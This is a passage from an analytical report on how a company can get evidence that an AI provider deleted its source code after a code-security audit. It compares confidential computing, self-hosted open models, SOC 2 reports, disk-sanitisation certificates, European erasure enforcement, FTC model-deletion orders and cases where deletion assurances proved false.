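- Does OpenAI publish the expected measurements, and can an outsider inspect the software behind them?
- Does the attestation cover the weights and the graphics chips, or only the main processor?
- Does Private Safety Processing run inside the same isolated environment or somewhere else?
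- What happens when a server fails its check: does the request stop, or go to an ordinary server?

Unless the answer to the first question is yes, a client would learn only that some fixed program handled its code, and would have to take OpenAI's word for what the program does. That would still be of some use, because OpenAI could not change the program for one client, or under a court order, without changing the measurement.

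Private Inference also covers only the model's part of an audit. The agent still needs a sandbox for the repository and somewhere to keep transcripts and findings. If these are on OpenAI's ordinary servers, those servers hold the client's code too. As with EFS, it is safer for the client to run the agent's tools itself.

### Attacks on the hardware

All these guarantees depend on the chip, and in 2025 several groups of researchers showed how someone with physical access to a server could defeat its protections by exploiting the way it encrypts memory. For speed, the processors they attacked always turn the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled value. Someone watching the traffic between processor and memory can therefore see when a value repeats and, with enough repetitions, work out secret keys.

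Two attacks published in the autumn of 2025, Battering RAM and WireTap, worked on servers with older DDR4 memory. Battering RAM used a circuit board that cost about 50 dollars to build. That October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which extended the approach to DDR5, the memory in current servers, with equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. They recovered keys that Intel systems use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one, and the researchers showed that this also undermines the protection of AI programs on Nvidia's graphics chips.

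Intel and AMD replied that their designs do not aim to withstand attacks in which somebody attaches a device to the memory. Nvidia said that physical security at data centres can reduce the risk.

Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany described StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors that could let whoever controls a server's main software interfere with a protected program. AMD has issued fixes, so a client's check should reject any server whose attestation shows out-of-date firmware.

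The chip makers' reply is reasonable if the attacker is a remote hacker. It is much less reassuring for a client who wants protection from the provider, because the provider, or the cloud company it rents from, can open the server and attach a device. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says more generally that these systems don't offer the kind of guarantees end-to-end encryption does, and that users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, the network operators and the abuse monitoring.

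Spreading an audit over many machines limits the damage from a single tampered server. If one server in 1,000 is compromised and each of the 200 sessions goes to a server at random, the chance that at least one session reaches the compromised server is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. That session would expose 100,000 tokens, at most 2 percent of the payments company's code. But spreading the audit doesn't help against a provider that has extracted an attestation key, since it could make any number of fake servers look genuine until the chip maker revoked the key.

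Even so, confidential computing makes it harder for a provider to break its retention promise. Without it, one engineer can break the promise unknowingly by leaving a debugging log on, as seems to have happened with MiniMax's stored links. Under confidential computing, someone has to physically tamper with a server or knowingly forge an attestation. I expect that large companies leave logs on by mistake quite often and that tampering or forgery is very rare, though no data exist on either rate.

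Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the chip. In multi-party computation, for example, several computers each hold a share of the input that is meaningless on its own, and they compute the answer together. *OpenPcc* cites SPRINT, which combines this with differential privacy for language models, but the provider has to fine-tune the model before serving it this way. *OpenPcc* describes isolated hardware as far more practical.

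### Running the model on the client's own machines

A client that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't need a promise from a provider. If the server has no outside connection, the code can't leave through the network, whatever the model or the surrounding software does. A company that can't check the inference program's source code line by line can rely on this isolation instead. The client can also hash the weights before and after the audit to confirm that they haven't changed.

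One server could handle the computing. A model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has 1.5 terabytes, which leaves room for the keys and values of several sessions. With a prompt cache, the payments audit processes about 20 million new tokens, of which the model might write 4 million. At 5,000 tokens a second for reading and 500 for writing, that takes about three hours.

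Buying such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars, which is hard to justify for an audit that takes an afternoon. Renting one at two dollars per chip-hour would cost about 50 dollars, but then another company owns the machine and has to be trusted. A rented server with confidential computing is a good compromise. Anyone can inspect the serving software and weights that the attestation refers to, since both are public, and the remaining risk is mostly in the hardware.

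The drawback of an open model is that it misses more flaws. In late 2026 the best open models were some months behind the strongest closed ones, and security work has been one of the areas where the strongest models stand out. The payments company can measure the difference without exposing its own code. It could plant 50 realistic flaws in a public payment system and have both models audit it. If the closed model finds 40 and the open one 30, the company has a rough estimate of how many more flaws it would miss by keeping its code in-house.

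Repeating the audit may recover some of the loss, because extra runs on the company's own server cost little. If each run found each flaw with a probability of 60 percent, independently of earlier runs, five runs would find 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99 percent, of the flaws. But the model probably misses the same kinds of flaws each time. A second open model from a different developer might find more new flaws than a fifth run of the first.

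A client that hosts its own audit is also responsible for deleting the transcripts, findings and backups, which accumulate on its disks just as they would on a provider's. If the payments company hires a consultancy that runs an open model in the consultancy's office, its code still goes to an outside company, probably one with a smaller security team than the provider's.

Running a closed model on the client's machines would require hiding the weights from the client, and Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a way to do this. The isolated environment receives the key to the model only after its identity has been verified. The weights stay encrypted until they are inside protected memory, where even the machine's administrator can't read them. But the provider would then have to trust the client, who would have the physical access that TEE.fail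 requires. After the 2025 attacks, a frontier provider has good reason to refuse, since it would be risking weights that can cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

### What the payments company would get from each design

| Design | What it can show | Who can check | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the client's cloud, with its own key | Where the stored records are, when the provider's software used the key, and that the client has deleted its own copy | The client, from its cloud provider's logs | The provider's servers and monitor made no second copy, and no exception for flagged content applied |
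| Confidential computing at the provider | A particular program, and perhaps a particular model, processed the code on a genuine chip | The client, and anyone to whom it gives the saved attestations and the list of approved builds | Somebody competent inspected the program, its outputs leak nothing, and nobody broke the hardware or stole a signing key |
| Open model on the client's own disconnected server | The code did not leave the company over the network | The client's own staff; outsiders would have to inspect the server or believe the company | The server really was disconnected, and the company protects its own disks and backups |

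The company can also combine the designs. Suppose its fraud-detection rules and settlement logic make up 25,000 of its 500,000 lines. It could audit those with an open model on its own server and send the other 95 percent to a frontier model through a confidential service, replacing the missing modules with short descriptions. This would keep the most sensitive code on the company's own server, but neither model would see enough of the code to find flaws that arise only from how the two parts interact.

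Whichever design the company chooses, it should replace every password and key in the repository and its history before the audit starts, so that any copies left afterward no longer work.

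## What have audits of data deletion been able to prove?

Few clients can insist on confidential computing, and few will run their own model. Most will get evidence from a deletion audit, as companies have long offered for other data. In such an audit, a client, a regulator or an outside assessor checks whether an organisation deleted what it said it deleted.

A deletion auditor at the payments company's provider would start with documents and work towards the machines:

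1. Read the retention policy and compare it with the client's contract.
2. Get the system inventory, which lists every place where client data can end up.
3. Pick a sample of deletion requests and expired records, and ask for the log entry that shows each deletion.
4. Search the live systems for some of the records in the sample.
5. Ask when backups expire, and what happens to deleted records if someone restores one.
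6. Collect the certificates for discarded disks and the statements of subcontractors.

The inventory matters most because the auditor samples only the systems listed on it. MiniMax's security monitoring kept a store of links from customers' prompts, and a store like that is easy to leave off an inventory.

### What an accountant signs

A business client is most likely to receive a SOC 2 Type II report. SOC 2 is a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants for examining a service company's controls, such as access rules and deletion jobs. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The company describes its system, and its management signs an assertion about it. An independent accounting firm then tests the controls, lists the results with any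 exceptions, and signs an opinion.

A SOC 2 opinion gives reasonable assurance that a company's controls worked well enough for it to meet its own commitments. It does not certify that any particular client's data is gone. The company also decides much of what the accountants examine. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but confidentiality and privacy are optional, and the requirement to dispose of confidential information falls under confidentiality. A report on security alone may therefore contain no test of deletion. The company can exclude its subcontractors from the audit as well.

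Sampling limits the result further. Suppose 10,000 client records expired during the year and the accountants check 25. If the deletion job failed for 10 percent of the records, the accountants have a 93 percent chance of picking at least one failure. If it failed for 1 percent, the chance is 22 percent. If it failed only for the payments company's record, the chance is 0.25 percent.

A SOC 2 report can cover transcripts if the company's description of its system includes where it stores them. The standard criteria do not cover which data trained a model, and they cover findings or summaries only if the company treats them as confidential information. A client should read the system description before the auditor's opinion, because even a favorable opinion does not help if it covers the wrong systems.

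### A certificate for a disk

When a company discards a storage device, it may issue a certificate of sanitisation. The usual reference in the United States is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), which the standards agency NIST revised in September 2025. It describes sanitisation as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Whether a device counts as sanitised therefore depends on the attacker's resources. Overwriting a drive may prevent someone with ordinary software from recovering the data, while shredding it should prevent a laboratory from doing so.

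The 2025 revision also distinguishes verification from validation. According to Blancco, a company that sells erasure software, verification confirms that the erasure operation finished successfully, and validation confirms that it made the target data unrecoverable. The difference matters for a flash drive, which keeps spare memory that ordinary overwriting doesn't reach, so the software could report success while fragments of a transcript survive.

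A certificate usually identifies the device, the method and the person responsible, but it doesn't cover other devices that held the same files. It is also poorly suited to cloud storage, because a cloud service spreads each client's records over many drives shared with other clients and won't shred those drives when one client's security audit ends. The practical alternative for a single client is cryptographic erasure, which means destroying the key to encrypted data. A client that doesn't hold the key itself has to trust that the provider encrypted everything and kept no second copy of the key.

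If a drive held model checkpoints, its certificate would cover those too. But a provider copies weights to every machine that runs the model, so one drive's certificate would be very weak evidence that the model no longer exists.

### What 32 regulators found

European law gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data, within limits. In 2025, 32 data protection authorities checked how organisations handle such requests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body in which the national authorities work together, published the combined results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026).

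The authorities contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 completed questionnaires. Twenty-three authorities treated the exercise as fact-finding, while nine opened or continued formal investigations, each covering a handful of organisations. Only some authorities asked for internal documents and compared them with the answers. A few let organisations answer anonymously.

The results probably make compliance look better than it is. Four of the authorities that wrote to the most organisations had response rates between 0.6 and 14 percent. The EDPB suggests that some organisations didn't reply because they had no procedure for erasure or feared an investigation. Nearly two-thirds of the authorities rated compliance as only "average", even among the organisations that did reply.

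Seventeen authorities found missing, incomplete or outdated procedures. Some organisations thought closing a customer's account was enough, although the data stayed in their internal systems, and one assumed that emails didn't count. Others claimed to have anonymised records instead of deleting them, but had only masked part of each record or replaced the names with codes.

Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no procedure for removing a person's data from backups and waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. Many also left backups out when handling erasure requests, without giving a reason.

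A short wait may be acceptable, but restoring a backup can undo a deletion. Suppose the provider deletes the payments company's transcripts on 1 April and a server fails on 10 April. If engineers restore the backup from 31 March, the transcripts return to the live system, while the deletion log still lists them as deleted. The EDPB advises organisations to keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to restored systems. A deletion auditor can test this by asking about the most recent restoration and searching the restored system for records that should have been deleted.

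The EDPB also tells organisations to verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it. It praises software that automatically records each deletion, and companies that test whether their staff follow the procedure by sending them fake requests.

The authorities mostly verified how organisations said they worked. A similar exercise for AI providers could cover transcripts containing personal data, such as programmers' names in a Git history. It would not cover model weights, and none of the seven recurring problems the EDPB lists concerns trained models.

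### When regulators ask about the weights

The EDPB had dealt with models separately in December 2024, after a request from Ireland's authority. Its Opinion 28/2024 (EDPB, 2024) said that a model trained on personal data is not always free of it. Information can remain "absorbed" in the weights, even if they contain no readable record. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of getting personal data out of it is insignificant for every person in the training data, whether by examining the model directly or by querying it. The assessment must consider all the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

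The company has to supply the evidence. An authority can examine how the company chose and filtered its training data, whether it used differential privacy, and who tested the model, when and how. The tests may include membership inference and attempts to extract training data. The EDPB warns that passing them is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. A "mere assertion" of anonymity is not enough, and if the documents don't support the claim, the authority can treat this as a breach of the law. This puts a regulator in a much stronger position than a client, which normally has to find the evidence itself.

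But the Opinion's standard is that nobody can obtain personal data from the model, whereas exact retraining requires a model that never trained on the data. A provider could train on the payments company's repository, show that nobody can extract the engineers' names, and meet the Opinion's standard. The model might still complete the 7,350-dollar refund limit, which isn't personal data.

If a company broke the law in training a model, authorities can order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. The EDPB mentions retraining as something a company could offer instead. An order to erase a frontier model over one client's names seems very unlikely, given the cost of training another.

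Later decisions have done little to show how the Opinion works in practice. Italy's authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros over ChatGPT in a decision dated 2 November 2024, before the Opinion. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls this the only final European enforcement decision about the period when generative AI reached the public. A Rome court annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled solely on jurisdictional grounds, finding that Ireland's authority had taken over responsibility for OpenAI before the Italian decision, and did not consider whether the training was lawful.

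Regulators got more from negotiation. Meta paused its plans to train on Europeans' public posts for nearly a year and resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way to object, measures to remove identifying details, and filters on the model's output. That month, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop the training after a summary review that drew on the Opinion. The court weighed the safeguards Meta described but did not measure what a trained model retains.

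France's data protection authority, the CNIL, may come closer to that. Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026) reports that in February the CNIL and several other French agencies invited organisations to try PANAME, an open-source library for auditing AI models with data-extraction and re-identification tests. A regulator could demand access to a model to run these tests. They would still be limited by the weak signals that make membership inference unreliable for text that a large model trained on only once.

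### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further than European regulators by ordering companies to destroy models. Its best-documented case is against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever and used customers' pictures to develop face recognition. According to the FTC, the company promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts but kept them indefinitely.

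The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum covered the equivalents of all three places where a client's code could remain after a security audit, which are the transcripts, the derived data and the weights. The *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos and videos of people who had left. It gave the company 90 days to delete face embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe a face, unless the person had consented. Everalbum also had to destroy, by then, any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users.

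Everalbum had to prove much less than the FTC ordered it to do. For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The order runs for 20 years and lets the FTC demand records within ten days, interview staff who agree to it, and pose as a customer. But it does not require an outside expert to search Everalbum's computers for remaining copies. A model file on an engineer's laptop would be found only if somebody mentioned it or an investigator already suspected it was there.

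A clause worth copying into a contract required Everalbum to describe anything a legal duty prevented it from deleting, name that duty, and send another sworn statement within 30 days after the duty ended. Under a clause like this, a client would at least know if its logs fell under a court's preservation order, as some of OpenAI's customers' logs did in 2025.

Commissioner Rohit Chopra's reason for targeting the models was that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to the World Privacy Forum, a research group. The FTC used the same remedy in 2022, when WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had to destroy algorithms built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission. In December 2023, the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years because its system had wrongly flagged shoppers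 as likely thieves. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any models made from them, and tell other companies that had received the images to do the same. In both cases, compliance again rested on written statements.

The FTC may be giving up deletion as a remedy. Law360, a legal news service, describes deletion as common in settlements under the former FTC chair Lina Khan. The March 2026 settlement with OkCupid, a dating site that gave nearly three million user photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, did not require it. Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Nine days later, it told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on the photos and had not shared the photos with anyone else. Clarifai has not said how long the models were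 in use, and nobody outside the company knows whether other models derive from them.

### Certificates that proved false

The best-known false assurance about deletion concerns Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. In 2014 the psychologist Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz to collect Facebook data about participants and their friends, and passed it to the consultancy's parent company. Facebook later estimated that the quiz had affected up to 87 million people.

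After The Guardian exposed the transfer of Facebook users' data to Cambridge Analytica in December 2015, Facebook demanded that the data be deleted and collected signed certificates from those involved. Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, said that he only had to tick a box, sign the form and send it back. On 16 March 2018, Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica, citing reports that it had not deleted everything. The next day, The New York Times reported that it had seen a set of the raw data. Facebook sent in forensic investigators a few days later, but they withdrew at the request of the UK's data protection regulator, which was seeking a warrant for its own search.

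For more than two years, Facebook's only evidence of deletion was signed certificates from parties it had reason to distrust, and it had no access to their computers. By the time it got the certificates, the data had passed through several hands, and one holder's certificate doesn't prove that the others deleted their copies. The consultancy had also used the data to predict people's personalities, and an audit that searched only for the original profiles would have missed those predictions. In December 2019 the FTC ordered the consultancy to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it, but the company was already bankrupt.

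PowerSchool, which makes student records software for schools, accepted an even weaker assurance. In December 2024 an intruder used stolen login details to copy student and teacher records. PowerSchool paid a ransom for a promise to delete the files and received a video that appeared to show this being done. In May 2025, extortionists contacted school districts in the United States and Canada with samples from the same theft.

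A video can show that someone deleted one copy, but the thieves could have made another before they started recording. AI providers are not extortionists and have reputations to lose, but the case still matters to clients because thieves do steal from AI companies, as the break-ins that Dragos found show. Even if a provider deletes every copy of a transcript it holds, it can't delete one that a thief has already taken.

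### California's coming audits

California is about to test regular deletion audits on the whole data broker industry, which consists of companies that sell personal data about people they have no direct relationship with. Under the state's Delete Act of 2023, Californians can send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days and act on them.

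From January 2028, each broker must hire an independent auditor every three years to check its compliance, and must give the report to the state's privacy agency on request. The agency can seek a penalty of 200 dollars a day for each unfulfilled request. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days could owe 6 million dollars.

The audits have several advantages over a certificate. An outsider does the checking, the broker can't avoid it, and the auditor can compare the broker's records with the state's list of requests. An auditor could take 500 names from the list and search the broker's database for them. AI security audits have no equivalent list, although a client could keep its own record of every repository it sent and the date by which each copy should be deleted.

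The law would not normally apply to a provider that audits code, because the provider has a direct relationship with its client and doesn't sell the data. It also protects people, not trade secrets. California's wider privacy law counts inferences about a person as personal information, and since 2025 it has also recognised that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. It is unclear whether the auditors will look for it there, and the first compulsory reports are more than a year away.

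| Check | Who looked, and at what | What the method would reach after a security audit |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | An accounting firm, at controls and samples within the company's chosen scope | Transcripts, if in scope; derived data if the company counts it as confidential; not weights |
| NIST sanitisation certificate | Usually the company or its disposal contractor, at one device | Whatever was on that device, but no other copy |
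| European erasure action | Regulators, mostly at questionnaires and some documents | Transcripts with personal data; not weights |
| Opinion 28/2024 | Regulators, who can demand documents, tests and access to the model | Personal data in weights, as far as the tests can detect it |
| FTC model-deletion orders | Company officers, who swear to the deletion; the FTC can demand records | All three on paper, without an independent search |
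| Cambridge Analytica and PowerSchool | Nobody outside, before the assurances failed | Nothing beyond the signer's word or a video |
| Delete Act audits, from 2028 | An independent auditor, at a broker's compliance | Stored data and inferences about people; weights uncertain |

### Are audits of procedures worth having?

None of this proves deletion, and better auditing can't fix that, because a dishonest provider could keep a copy on a machine that isn't on the inventory and pass every audit.

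But most of the known failures at AI hosting companies were mistakes, which an audit can find. The payments company could combine the regulators' idea of fake requests with canaries, which are unique strings planted so that they can be searched for later. Before the security audit, it would send the provider a dummy repository full of canaries and wait until the deletion date. A deletion auditor with access to the provider's storage would then search for the strings in the logs, the monitoring store and a restored backup.

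This overcomes the main weakness of a planted key. An unused key might lower a 30 percent chance of a stray log only to 29 percent. If the auditor's search would find such a log 80 percent of the time, a clean result lowers the same 30 percent to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8 percent

The auditor could also search the provider's training datasets for the strings, which would catch transcripts about to be used for training but miss most derived data. The provider must not know which repository is the dummy, or it could handle that one more carefully.

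An audit works against deliberate fraud mainly by making the lie harder to keep up. An unaudited provider can break its promise silently, but to deceive an auditor, managers have to sign a false assertion and engineers have to hide systems or forge logs, and any of them could talk. If 20 people knew, and each had a 2 percent chance of speaking out in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within three years would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent. A signed false assertion also gives a client or prosecutor something specific to prove in court, and the signer risks a perjury charge.

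This deterrent depends on the penalty. If the provider's contract limits damages to the audit fees, perhaps a few thousand dollars, even a proven lie would cost it little under the contract, although losing other customers might cost it a great deal. The payments company should therefore negotiate the limit on damages along with the right to inspect. It should also ask for a statement, signed by a named officer, that lists the systems searched, the copies that remain and the reason for keeping each one.
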